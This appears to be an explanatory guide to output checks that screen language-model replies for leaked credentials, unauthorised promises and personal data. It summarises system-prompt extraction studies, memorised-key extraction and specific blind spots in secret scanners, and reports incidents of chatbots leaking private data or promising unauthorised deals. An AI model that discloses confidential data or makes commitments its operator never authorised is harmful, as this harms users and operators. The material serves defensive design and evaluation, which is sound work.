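# Checking AI Replies for Leaked Secrets and Unsupported Promises Before Release

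## What is an output check, and where does it sit?

An output check is software that inspects a language model's reply after the model writes it and before anyone receives it. The check can release this candidate reply, change it or withhold it. Organisations add one when they let customers or staff use a model, for example to book flights with an airline or ask a bank about an account. Vendors usually sell these checks as "guardrails", a broader term that also covers controls on the model's input.

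An output check can screen for almost anything, from profanity to praise of a competitor. Two kinds of reply have caused particular trouble in public: those that contain a secret the reader should not have, and those that make a promise the organisation never authorised or its software cannot carry out. In 2023 a sales bot at a Chevrolet dealership accepted an offer of one dollar for a new Tahoe and treated the deal as legally binding. In 2024 Slack AI, an assistant inside the workplace chat service, leaked data from a user's private channels. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists both among other incidents. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports a later case in which a car dealer went back on its chatbot's offer.

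### One question, from customer to reply

Suppose a customer of an online kitchen shop writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. This message is a small part of what the model receives.

The operator, the organisation that runs the assistant, has already written a system prompt. These standing instructions go to the model with every conversation and set the assistant's name, its tone, and what it may discuss or offer. Next, search software finds passages in the shop's help articles that match the question, here the returns policy, and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model may then make a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. Here it requests the customer's order, and the software returns the order record as more text.

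The model uses all of this to write a candidate reply. The output check receives that reply and, in some designs, also the policy passages, the tool records and the customer's identity. Whatever the check releases goes to the customer.

When the model starts writing, its input already contains a lot that the customer should not see. The order record might include a courier's phone number or an internal fraud score. Labels mark whether text came from the operator, the customer or a tool, but Serpa and colleagues explain that these labels are conventions. The model processes everything as one stream and has to infer which parts are privileged.

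### Why an instruction is not a check

The obvious alternative to an output check is to put rules in the system prompt, such as never revealing internal notes or offering a refund outside the policy. Operators should do this, and it often works. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models each held a secret number in the prompt and faced five blunt requests for it, repeated with four different numbers. No model revealed its number in any of the 160 attempts. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 models in 99 scenarios where the user's instructions conflicted with the operator's. Average compliance with the operator across the models ranged from 78% to 93%, depending on the form of the operator's constraint, and the best model came close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% compliance for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests of the same kind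 of conflict.

These numbers measure how often models obey, but they do not identify the replies in which a model disobeyed. An operator who adds a rule to the prompt makes obedience more likely, but still does not know whether the reply waiting for release follows the rule. Even if a model resisted 99.99% of hostile attempts, a million attempts would produce about a hundred successes, and nothing in the prompt would identify them.

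For many models the odds are much worse than that. Serpa and colleagues tested 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Each model was given a random 16-character code and told never to reveal it, while an AI agent directed by a human researcher tried to talk it into doing so. Of these models, 296 disclosed the code at least once, 50 were still pending when the study closed, and the team discarded 17. These results are weak evidence of how models treat ordinary customers, because a single disclosure under sustained pressure was enough to count. The catalogue also includes many cheap or niche models. But if the secret gives access to a database, one disclosure is enough to expose the data.

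A model can break rules with no attacker present, simply because it has been given too many. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as a word count, a forbidden word or an exact closing sentence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of replies with 10 rules, 24% with 40, and none with 80. The measure is strict, since one stray exclamation mark can fail the whole reply, and results for formatting rules may not hold for confidentiality rules. Still, system prompts tend to grow into long lists, and the operator cannot tell beforehand which rule the model will break.

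*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It recommends inspecting the output with an independent system rather than relying on instructions in the prompt.

### "Trust, but verify"

The slogan for this arrangement comes from Shreya Rajpal's conference talk *Trust, but Verify* (2023), which applied a proverb best known from Cold War arms control to software built on language models. Rajpal, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, began by contrasting models with databases. A correct database query about last month's spending returns what the records hold every time, so other programs can rely on it. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and errors compound when other software acts on its answers. Prompts do not remove the problem,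 and Rajpal had also seen them stop working after a provider updated the model behind them.

Her proposal was to pass every output through a verification suite, a set of independent tests chosen for the application, and to use the output only if the suite passes. When a test fails, the system can send the failed text back to the model along with the rule it broke and request another attempt, a step known as a re-ask. Rajpal credited this loop to Alex Graveley, the creator of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. (A re-ask is one of several possible responses to a failure; removing the offending part and declining to answer are others.)

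Rajpal's worked example is a help-centre chatbot. A customer asks how to change a password, and the model invents a location for the setting. A test compares the answer with the retrieved help articles and finds no support for that part. The model gets the articles again with a note of what was wrong, and its second answer passes. She called this a toy example. It assumes the hard part, which is a test that can reliably spot the invented sentence, and repeating the loop does not improve a poor test.

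Her company's framework also put the same requirements into the prompt before the model call, so the proposal used prompts and checks together. Stating a rule in the prompt makes a good reply more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the operator also tests the reply against the rule afterwards.

### Checks before, during and after the model call

Toolkits have since spread checks along the whole path from question to reply. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the guide to a toolkit called NeMo Guardrails, describes checks on the user's message, on retrieved documents, on the course of the dialogue, on tool calls and on the output. For the cracked kettle, the main positions look like this:

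| Position | What the check inspects | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | The customer's message | A card number typed by mistake |
| After retrieval | Help articles | A page meant only for staff |
| Around a tool call | The request and its result | A refund above the limit; a courier's phone number |
| After the model call | The candidate reply | A leaked key; an offer outside the policy |

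Products run checks at different points. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes a check on each tool result before the model reads it, which can keep a secret out of the model's input. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library separates a "preflight" stage, which runs before the model starts, from an input stage, which runs in parallel with the model to save time. According to the same guide, if a check crashes, the system carries on as though the check had found nothing, unless the developer turns on a stricter mode.

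An output check can evaluate only what passes through the point where it sits. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) start from this principle in *guardscope*, their study of agents (models that act through tools), but it holds generally. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when several agents pass work between them, output guardrails run only on the agent that produces the final output. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to any tool that has side effects. Even a perfect check on the final message cannot reverse a refund that a tool paid out two steps earlier.

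The output check is the last step before a reply reaches the reader, so it can still block a bad reply after an attack has influenced the agent. For this reason, *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for agents in commercial use, makes it the final enforcement point. The paper's list of prohibited outputs includes disclosures of confidential data and "hallucinated capabilities", which are claims that the agent can do things it cannot.

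### How a secret gets into a reply

Assistants routinely hold confidential material while they work. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) lists credentials, system instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation. A credential is any string that grants access to a system, such as a password, a private key, or an API key, which lets one program use another's service. Confidential material can get from storage into a reply by five main routes.

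- **The system prompt.** A developer pastes a database password into the instructions so that a tool will work. OWASP's advice is to keep such values out of the prompt entirely.
- **A retrieved file.** The search step pulls in a page that answers the question and also contains something private, such as a staff wiki article with a working key in its example code.
- **A tool result.** The order lookup returns the whole record when the model needed only the delivery date.
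- **Another user's stored data.** An assistant that searches shared messages, or keeps a memory across conversations, can bring one person's material into another person's reply. The Slack AI leak belongs here.
- **Training data.** Models can memorise passages and repeat them. If the shop trained its model further on old support tickets, a customer's address might surface with no trace of it anywhere in the current conversation, so a comparison between the reply and the model's input would miss it.

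*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys data risks from training through retrieval to agents' tools. It places output moderation at deployment, after all the data has gone in.

When designing a checker, whether the operator could have listed the secret in advance often matters more than how it got into the reply. A shop knows its own API keys and the names of its unreleased products, so it can give the check a list to compare against each reply. It has no such list for the key that an employee pasted into a wiki page last year, but keys tend to have a recognisable form, which much confidential information lacks.

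In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance restricted to HR and management, but nothing in its name or text indicates the restriction. Across 60 cases built on this principle, each of five models committed the violation in 54 to 59. Wu and Gong deliberately removed every label, so the result measures the effect of missing information, not how careful the models were. Their cases concern actions such as sharing and emailing, but a checker that reads only a candidate reply lacks the same information.

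### Three kinds of checker

A rule is a fixed test that always returns the same result for the same text, such as a pattern that matches the opening characters and length of a particular vendor's API keys. Rules take little compute, but they test only the form of the text.

A classifier is a trained model that assigns text to a category, usually with a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the check acts. *Fence* (2026) describes small classifiers for financial applications, including one that detects off-topic questions. They were more accurate and cheaper than larger, prompted language models. Both tasks in that comparison were checks on users' messages, so the result may not hold for replies. It fits Rajpal's advice to save large models for the tests that need them.

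A model judge is a language model instructed to decide whether a reply meets a written standard. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a judge receives a customer-support agent's rulebook, the dialogue and the case records, and compares several possible answers for breaches. The paper uses the judge's score to train the agent, but an output check can also have a judge look for breaches in a single reply. A judge can apply standards that can't be written as a pattern, but its results are less repeatable than a pattern's. Rajpal ran one evaluation with a model judge five times, with the same setup and the model's randomness set to zero, and got different numbers. Serpa and colleagues advise against letting a model judge alone decide anything consequential.

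In practice the categories overlap. The output check in *Persona Guardrail* is a general-purpose language model that its developers use as a classifier.

Whatever the kind, three figures describe how well a checker works. Suppose a shop has people read 1,000 candidate replies and then compares their verdicts with the check's. The counts here are invented:

| | Check flags it | Check releases it | Total |
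|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reply | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good reply | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad replies that the check catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are bad, here 40 of 60, or about 67%. The false alarm rate is the share of good replies that the check flags, here 20 of 950, or about 2%. Precision and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 20 mistaken flags, but they divide by different totals. Precision falls as bad replies become rarer, even if the checker has not changed. A buyer needs more than one of these figures to judge a vendor's checker.

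### One reply, two problems

Suppose the model tells the customer with the cracked kettle, "I'm sorry about that! I found your order with key shop_live_EXAMPLE4471, and we'll refund the full $89 today." The shop's policy allows refunds for damage within 30 days of delivery, but this kettle arrived five months ago.

A rule can detect the key by matching the string, without information about the customer or the shop's products, and the verdict would be the same for every customer. A longer list of forbidden phrases would not help with the refund, because the same sentence would be correct for someone whose kettle came last week. To judge it, the check needs the returns policy, the delivery date from the order record, and some account of who may grant exceptions.

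The check that catches the refund also can't replace the one that catches the secret. A grounding check tests whether source documents support the claims in a reply, and a leaked fact may be well supported. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes a referral scheme in which a tool can expose the bonus owed to the person who sent an invitation, while the customer in the chat is the friend who was invited. The records would confirm the amount, so a grounding check would pass the reply, and stopping it requires a rule about who may be told the amount.

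## How can a checker recognise a leaked credential?

The key in the kettle reply, shop_live_EXAMPLE4471, is easy to spot by its form. Programmers have long left keys like it in published code, and security companies built secret scanners to find them. An output check can run the same tests on a candidate reply.

A scanner usually starts with a quick pattern match to pick out suspicious strings, then applies slower tests to decide which of them matter. If it tries the key to see whether it works, it does so last. An operator can also compare each reply with the secrets it already knows, which a scanner of strangers' code can't do.

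### Prefixes and patterns

Many providers begin their keys with fixed characters. Key identifiers for Amazon's cloud start with AKIA, and one kind of GitHub token starts with ghp_. A scanner describes each format with a regular expression, a compact notation for which characters may appear and how many. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) quotes one for the payment company Stripe. The expression matches "sk" or "pk", then "live" or "test", then 10 to 32 letters or digits, so it also matches an obvious dummy key such as sk_live_11111111111111.

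Products bundle many such patterns. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different model providers, documents more than 100 detectors in its guide *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)*, most of which each recognise a single provider's keys. The set-up in that guide masks keys in requests sent to the model but does not check replies.

Patterns can fail because of the character next to the key. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested a scanner Mishra had written, using keys generated from its own rules and placed in different surroundings, such as quotation marks or a web address. In ten of twelve settings, the scanner applied the right rule to more than 99.7% of keys. When a key ended in a hyphen, the figure was 52%. The affected patterns end with a "word boundary", a point where a letter or digit meets another kind of character.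 There is no such point between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so the pattern fails. The scanner reported none of the keys from the email service SendGrid that ended in a hyphen, which are about one in 64 if the last character is random.

Gitleaks, a widely used free scanner, had a different fault. Its patterns for six credential types listed the characters that could follow a key, but left out commas and closing brackets. In Mishra's tests, version 8.21.2 missed every key of those types that was followed by a comma or closing bracket. Keys in code are usually inside quotation marks, which are on the list, but keys in a chat reply are more likely to appear mid-sentence. The list also leaves out full stops, so Gitleaks would probably miss a key at the end of a sentence too. Operators should test a code scanner on keys in ordinary prose before adopting it.

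TruffleHog, another free scanner, was unaffected by the characters surrounding a key, but it recognised only six of the ten key types in the comparison when each key appeared alone. It reported every Amazon key identifier that had its companion secret in the same file but none that appeared alone, so it could miss a reply that leaks only half of such a pair.

### Checksums

Some tokens include a checksum, which is calculated from the rest of the token and can be used to detect errors. The last digit of a payment card number works the same way, so a website can reject most typing mistakes without contacting the bank. The last six characters of a GitHub token encode a longer checksum, calculated with a standard function called CRC32. A scanner can repeat the calculation offline, and fewer than one in a billion random strings would pass.

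This test is more useful on replies than on code, because language models invent keys. A model can write ghp_ followed by 36 plausible characters, but the last six are a checksum, which it is very unlikely to get right by chance. A string that passes may still be a revoked token, since revoking a token doesn't change its characters. The model may also have copied a real token and dropped one character, so a string that fails isn't necessarily harmless.

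Many formats have no checksum, but some have an internal structure that software can test. A JSON Web Token, a common kind of login token, consists of encoded fields that a program can decode. Gitleaks' rule for these tokens correctly rejected strings that Mishra had made with the right outline but random characters.

### Nearby words

Passwords have no standard format. In "the Wi-Fi password is tulip-harbour-9", the only clue is the word "password". Such cases are common: GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes half of incidents to "generic secrets", which no provider-specific pattern fits. (GitGuardian sells secret scanning.)

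Scanners also use nearby words to narrow down a vague pattern. A key for the fitness service Strava is just 40 letters and digits, so one rule requires the word "strava" within 40 characters of it. This method can produce false alarms on links to help pages, which are common in support replies. Basak and colleagues found that TruffleHog mistook part of a help-page address, "add-a-file-using-the-", for a GitLab token, because the pattern allowed hyphens and the word "gitlab" appeared earlier in the address.

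Replies often contain the word "password", usually without revealing one. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in English text about skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an AI agent. A keyword search flagged the descriptions of 4,127 skills, but many matches were harmless, such as a note that the user will need an API key. The team kept a match only if the surrounding three sentences also contained a verb such as "send" or "store", or wording typical of an attempt to manipulate the agent or its user. That left 309 skills. The drop shows that a keyword alone is weak evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show how many real leaks the filter discarded.

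### Entropy

Keys are usually random, so scanners also measure how evenly a string uses its characters. The measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the fraction of the string made up of a given character, and the sum runs over each distinct character. The result is in bits per character. A string of identical characters scores 0, and a string of n different characters scores log2 n, the maximum for that length.

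Take "password123". It has 11 characters: "s" appears twice and nine others appear once each. So

H = −(2/11) log2(2/11) − 9 × (1/11) log2(1/11) ≈ 0.45 + 2.83 = 3.28 bits per character.

One of the world's worst passwords therefore comes close to the maximum for its length, which is log2 11, or 3.46. The formula counts characters and ignores their order, so it can't detect that the string contains a dictionary word. Other strings give equally unhelpful results:

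| String | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| A random eight-character password | At most 3.00 |
| password123 | 3.28 |
| A 40-digit hexadecimal commit identifier | At most 4.00, usually about 3.7 |
| A secret 40-digit hexadecimal key | At most 4.00, usually about 3.7 |
| abcdefghijklmnop | 4.00 |
| ThisIsAReallyLongString | 4.09 |

Git, a version-control system, labels each saved change with a commit identifier, which developers share freely. Hexadecimal has only 16 digits, so neither a commit identifier nor a secret hexadecimal key can score above log2 16, or 4 bits, and no threshold can separate them. Basak and colleagues found many commit identifiers among the false alarms of the tools they tested. The last string in the table, also their example, scores almost the same as a random-looking 47-character string they set beside it.

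LiteLLM's default configuration sets the limit for its two entropy detectors at 3.0. Even a random eight-character password cannot exceed that, but much harmless text does. Some entropy tests also depend on the conventions of source code. The one in Mishra's scanner considers only strings of 20 characters or more inside quotation marks, so it would skip an unquoted key in a model's sentence. Entropy is good for discarding placeholders such as "xxxxxxxxxxxx", but a high score is weak evidence of a secret.

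### A trained second stage

By this point a scanner has a list of suspicious strings, many of them harmless. A person could sort most of them by reading the surrounding text, and a trained model can do the same. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach. Pattern matching first extracts a candidate string, then a language model reads it with about 200 characters of surrounding code and labels it "Secret" or "Non-sensitive".

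They tested two large general models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and several small ones that an organisation can run on its own hardware. The choice matters for an output check because sending suspicious strings to an outside model provider would disclose any secrets among them. Without further training or examples in the prompt, the small models did little better than guessing. With several examples in the prompt, the best of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reached about 79% precision and recall, still well below GPT-4o. After training on 24,000 labelled examples, the same model outperformed GPT-4o. It took about 0.19 seconds per string on one consumer graphics card, which a chat service could tolerate if few replies contain a suspicious string.

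Some designs need less computing power. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) uses an older language model, GPT-2 or BERT, only to convert each string into numbers, which a small classifier then uses to decide whether the string is a credential.

A second stage checks only what the patterns flag, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a key the patterns missed. An operator who cares most about missed keys should keep the patterns broad and let the model discard the false alarms.

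### Testing whether the key works

The most direct way to test a suspected key is to try it. A scanner sends the provider a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to. TruffleHog can do this for many services. If the provider accepts the key, the string is a real credential, which can't be confirmed by examining its characters alone.

A refusal from the provider is much weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the provider may be down, or the key may work only from inside the company's network or together with a second value. GitGuardian reports that teams that act only on keys they can automatically validate miss 46% of critical secrets. It also warns that a valid key isn't always dangerous, since it may give access to very little.

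The test also has risks of its own:

- It sends the suspected secret to another company. If the scanner has guessed the wrong provider, that company receives a credential it should never have seen.
- Using someone else's key without permission may break the law or the provider's terms. A key in a reply could belong to a stranger whose code was in the model's training data.
- A badly chosen request can change data, incur a charge or lock an account after repeated failures.
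- The key may be a decoy. *PHANTOM* (2026) studies honeytokens, fake credentials that defenders plant to catch intruders, and testing one sets off the alarm.

In the experiments for *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), the researchers sensibly sent only read requests to outside services and tried each secret only with the provider configured for it.

An output check seldom needs to test whether a key still works before withholding it. A customer asking about a kettle has no use for an API key, working or not, so the check can withhold the string at once. The test is useful afterwards, when the operator is deciding how urgently to replace the key, though for its own keys the operator can check its records instead. Operators are often slow to replace keys. Of the keys that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

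### Matching the operator's own secrets

The methods so far can detect secrets that nobody has listed in advance. A checker can also search the reply for exact matches to the operator's own list of secrets. This works whatever format the secret has, so it catches listed passwords that no pattern would recognise.

The list would be valuable to any intruder, but the operator can store hashes instead of plain text. A hash function turns a piece of text into a fixed-length value that is always the same for the same text and can't feasibly be reversed. Plain hashes still leave weak passwords exposed, because a thief can hash millions of likely passwords and look for matches. A keyed hash (usually HMAC) mixes a secret key into the calculation, so a thief who has only the list can't test any guesses.

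At set-up, the operator computes a keyed hash of each credential and gives the checker the hashes and the credentials' lengths. The checker splits each draft reply into candidate tokens, hashes each token with the same key and looks for a match among the stored hashes.

If the check splits the reply at spaces, "shop_live_EXAMPLE4471," keeps its comma, so its hash doesn't match the credential's. A safer method is to slide a window along the reply one character at a time, once for each credential length on the list, and hash the text in each window. A 2,000-character reply and credentials of five different lengths give about 10,000 windows, which an ordinary server can hash in well under a second. This method also avoids the punctuation faults that affected Gitleaks.

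The hashing key should be kept in a separate service, because anyone who has both the key and the list of hashes can test guesses against the list. Long random API keys would still be too hard to guess, but weak passwords would not. Passwords that are everyday words also cause false alarms. If the staff Wi-Fi password is "sunshine", the check will stop every reply containing that word until the password is changed to a better one.

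Exact matching fails when the reply contains only part of a secret or changes one character. The check can remove spaces and line breaks before hashing, and the operator can list hashes of overlapping fragments, but short fragments are easier to guess and more likely to appear in unrelated text. Matching doesn't help if the model expresses the secret in other words. The operator should add a new key's hash to the list before the key enters use, and keep an old key's hash there until the provider has revoked the key.

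### Planted markers

An operator can also create a fake secret solely to detect leaks. In their study of agent skills, Chen and colleagues gave each skill mock credentials containing a unique marker, so when a marker appeared in a log or a network request, they knew which skill had leaked it.

The same method can reveal that a model has copied out its system prompt. The operator adds a random string with no function, often called a canary, to the instructions. A customer's question gives the model no reason to write that string, so a reply that contains it almost certainly includes text copied from the prompt. A rule can search for the canary with practically no false alarms. If each version of the prompt has its own canary, a copy found online months later also shows which version leaked.

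A single marker can reveal copying only in the text around it. A model that repeats the first three paragraphs of its prompt won't reproduce a marker in the tenth, and a summary or translation may leave the marker out. Placing several markers throughout the prompt helps catch partial copying. The check can also look for long runs of words that the reply shares with the prompt, but it has to allow for sentences the operator wants the model to repeat, such as a greeting or a legal notice.

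A marker is most useful for alerting the operator, who can then review the whole conversation. Someone may have spent several turns trying to get the model to recite its instructions before it did.

### How well do detectors work?

Nearly all measurements of secret-detection tools come from source code. The standard comparison is now dated. In 2023, Basak and colleagues ran nine tools over 818 public code repositories, in which reviewers had labelled 97,479 suspicious strings by hand and judged 15,084 to be real secrets. No tool combined high precision with high recall. One, SpectralOps, raised about 1.5 million alerts.

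Later tests used different material and methods, so the rows below show the range of results and do not rank the tools:

| Detector and year of test | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner, 2023 | 818 code repositories | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks, 2023 | Same | 46% | 88% |
| TruffleHog, 2023 | Same | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps, 2023 | Same | 1% | 67% |
| GPT-4o with several examples, 2025 | 3,000 strings from those repositories | 93% | 95% |
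| Llama 3.1 8B after training, 2025 | Same | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| TruffleHog, 2026 | 194 credentials in live web applications | 90% | 37% |
| SingGuard-NSFA 9B, 2026 | 29,972 synthetic agent replies | 97% | 99% |

The recall figures for 2023 are generous because they counted a secret as found if the tool detected it anywhere in a repository, even if it missed other copies. An output check has to catch the copy in the reply it is checking. Under a stricter count that required the exact location, Gitleaks still reached 86%, but TruffleHog fell to 31% and GitHub's scanner to 3%. The labelled strings also came from a search with 761 patterns, so the test largely excluded secrets with no recognisable form.

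That last limitation also applies to the language models that Rahman and colleagues tested, since they judged only strings from the same collection. The collection's 15,084 real secrets include only 4,457 distinct ones, so copies of the same key may have appeared in both the training data and the test. Half the test strings were also secrets, a far higher share than in ordinary chat. The trained Llama model wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless strings and missed 37 of 1,500 secrets. If only one suspicious string in 1,000 were a real secret, the same error rates would produce about 975 correct flags and 2,660 false alarms per million strings, and precision would fall from 99.7% to about 27%. That could still be a workable number of flags for people to review.

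The 2026 result for TruffleHog comes from *Secrets That Survive Everything*, which tested scanners on what live web applications send to a browser. Of TruffleHog's 79 findings, 71 were correct, but it missed 123 credentials. SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms on the same material. In *Argus* (2025), TruffleHog raised 370 false alarms on ten popular repositories and Gitleaks raised 635. Mishra found that ranking three scanners by false alarms gave opposite orders on artificial examples and real code. A scanner's results on other text are a poor guide to how it will perform on a shop's replies.

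*WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched users' messages in a collection of chatbot conversations about code for API secrets, using patterns and then a small trained classifier. Of 209 conversations the researchers inspected by hand, 111 contained real secrets. The researchers caution that their classifier's high score on synthetic examples may not carry over to real text.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security team at Ant Group, tests replies themselves, in 133 languages. Its headline scores combine replies that expose credentials with replies that give dangerous commands or attack instructions. The training data has about 111,000 examples of the second kind and 6,300 of the first. A separate result allows a rough estimate for credentials alone. The 9B model's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, averaged 98.04% across the two kinds. Its F1 on leaked credentials must therefore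 have been at least 96%, even if it scored 100% on the other kind.

That score is high, but the test conditions were favourable. Language models wrote the test replies, seven models voted on the labels, and the team discarded replies without a clear vote. The training examples came from much the same process. For users' messages, the team also tested the 9B model on other researchers' material, and its F1 fell from 97% to 91%. The team reports no such test for replies.

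### Do models really emit working credentials?

There is good evidence that models emit real-looking keys, but less evidence that the keys work. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting three keys from Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-Codex 5.3, all deployed models. Each key matched text on public GitHub pages, so the models had probably memorised them in training. The team didn't test the keys, for ethical reasons, and some may have stopped working years ago. The team was also deliberately trying to extract keys, so the results give little indication of how often an ordinary question would produce one.

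In the team's controlled tests, which used small models trained on known keys, the models made up most of the key-like strings they produced. The share of plausible candidates that were real ranged from about 2% for OpenAI's format to 24% for Google's. A checker that matches key patterns would flag the made-up keys along with the real ones. Blocking a fake key does little harm, but an operator who counts every flag as a leak will overestimate the number of leaks.

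Agents have a more direct source of live keys, because they run software that needs them. Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found that 520 leaked credentials. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the problems in skills that leaked through carelessness. A programmer prints a token to the screen while testing and forgets to remove the line. On an ordinary computer, the token appears in a window and disappears, but an agent's software adds the output to the model's context, where a later question can bring it into a reply. The team confirmed leaks by running skills with mock credentials, but did not count how many working keys reached users this way.

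SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that 3.2% of public commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all commits. This doesn't show that the agent caused the difference. Its users may be less experienced or work on projects that need more keys, and a person may have typed the leaked key.

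Users also include keys in their messages, and *WildCode Revisited* found some that were still in use. A model asked to correct a script will often repeat the whole script, including any key in it. The user already has that key, but a check run only on the reply can't distinguish it from someone else's.

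## How can a checker tell which personal or confidential data a reader may see?

An API key in a customer-service reply is a leak no matter who reads it, but whether an address is a leak depends on the reader. Suppose the kitchen shop sends Dana Reed a new kettle, and someone asks the assistant where the parcel is. The model writes, "The kettle is on its way to Dana Reed at 14 Mill Lane." Dana needs this information if she is the one asking, but the same reply could put her in danger if the reader is a former partner with an old order number.

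A pattern matcher can recognise a house number followed by a street name, but it receives only the text, so even a better pattern would give the same result whoever the reader is. The operator can make it block every address or none. In an invented example, 1,000 replies contain an address and 995 of them go to the person who lives there. Blocking every address would stop all five leaks but also block 995 good replies, a precision of 0.5%.

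### Adding the reader to the check

The software around the model usually has the missing information. Along with the candidate reply, it can pass the check the customer number from the login session and the records that the model's tools returned. The check then takes four steps:

1. A recogniser marks "14 Mill Lane" as an address.
2. The check searches the tool records for that address and finds it on an order from customer 5512, Dana Reed.
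3. It compares 5512 with the customer number in the login session. A name in the chat doesn't count, since anyone can type "I'm Dana".
4. If the numbers match, the check releases the reply. Otherwise it withholds it.

Staff need a broader rule because their work involves other people's data. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a medical clinic. A reader's role must allow access to that kind of document, and for most personal records the reader must also have an assigned relationship with the person concerned. A doctor can therefore open only her own patients' charts. The software blocks anything the policy does not expressly permit, and a persuasive message can't change the decision because the wording of the request isn't considered. This check runs before the model receives a document, but an output check can apply the same rule to a reply.

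Some cases are harder to judge. A gift order links a friend's address to the buyer's account. Showing the buyer that address is harmless if the buyer typed it in, but less so if the friend has since moved and updated it. The shop's own returns address belongs to no customer, so the operator has to list it as public. If an address appears in no record, the model may have invented it or memorised it in training, and the check has no owner to compare with the reader. If the recogniser misses an address in step 1, the other steps never run.

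### Recognising personal data

For data with a fixed format, recognisers match patterns and often also verify a checksum. Payment card numbers use a checksum called the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits come to 22 and the others to 8, which makes 30, so the number passes.

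About one random number in ten also passes the checksum, so a long order number can look like a card number. The surrounding words help to tell them apart. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives detailed definitions for each type of personally identifiable information (PII). Under its definition, "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" contains no card number, even though the digits pass the checksum. "My credit card number ends in 4327" contains part of one, which a pattern for full numbers would miss.

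Names have no checksum and no fixed format, so recognisers find them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the words that refer to people, places or organisations. In "Mark will mark the parcel", the model should label only the first word.

Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit, combines both methods. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, explains how it works. Presidio uses patterns to find card numbers and email addresses, and a language-processing model to find names. It gives each result a type, a position in the text and a score, and the operator sets the minimum score. A pattern match scores 1.0 if a checksum confirms it and 0.85 otherwise. Developers chose these scores as weights, so 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance that the match is correct.

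### How accurate are the recognisers?

Presidio's results vary widely between tests. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio had perfect precision and recall for email addresses on two datasets, though it also masked many ordinary words as names. On *PIIBench* (2026), a collection of public datasets, Presidio's F1 for email addresses was 0.13, and it correctly identified none of the 23 card numbers. *PIIBench* counts a detection only if its type and exact boundaries match the labels, so a tool could hide the right text and still score zero.

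Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, compared their own small detector with several larger ones. They set each detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations for each type of data. The table gives recall on one multilingual test set, AI4Privacy, and a dash means that they could not make a fair comparison:

| Type of data | Hsu and Berlin's detector | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 |
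|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% |
| Passport number | 96.7% | – | 82.5% |
| Social security number | 92.3% | 49.4% | – |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% |

The 0.1% limit applies to each type separately, so an operator who switches on all 12 types in Hsu and Berlin's detector could see false alarms on up to 1.2% of conversations.

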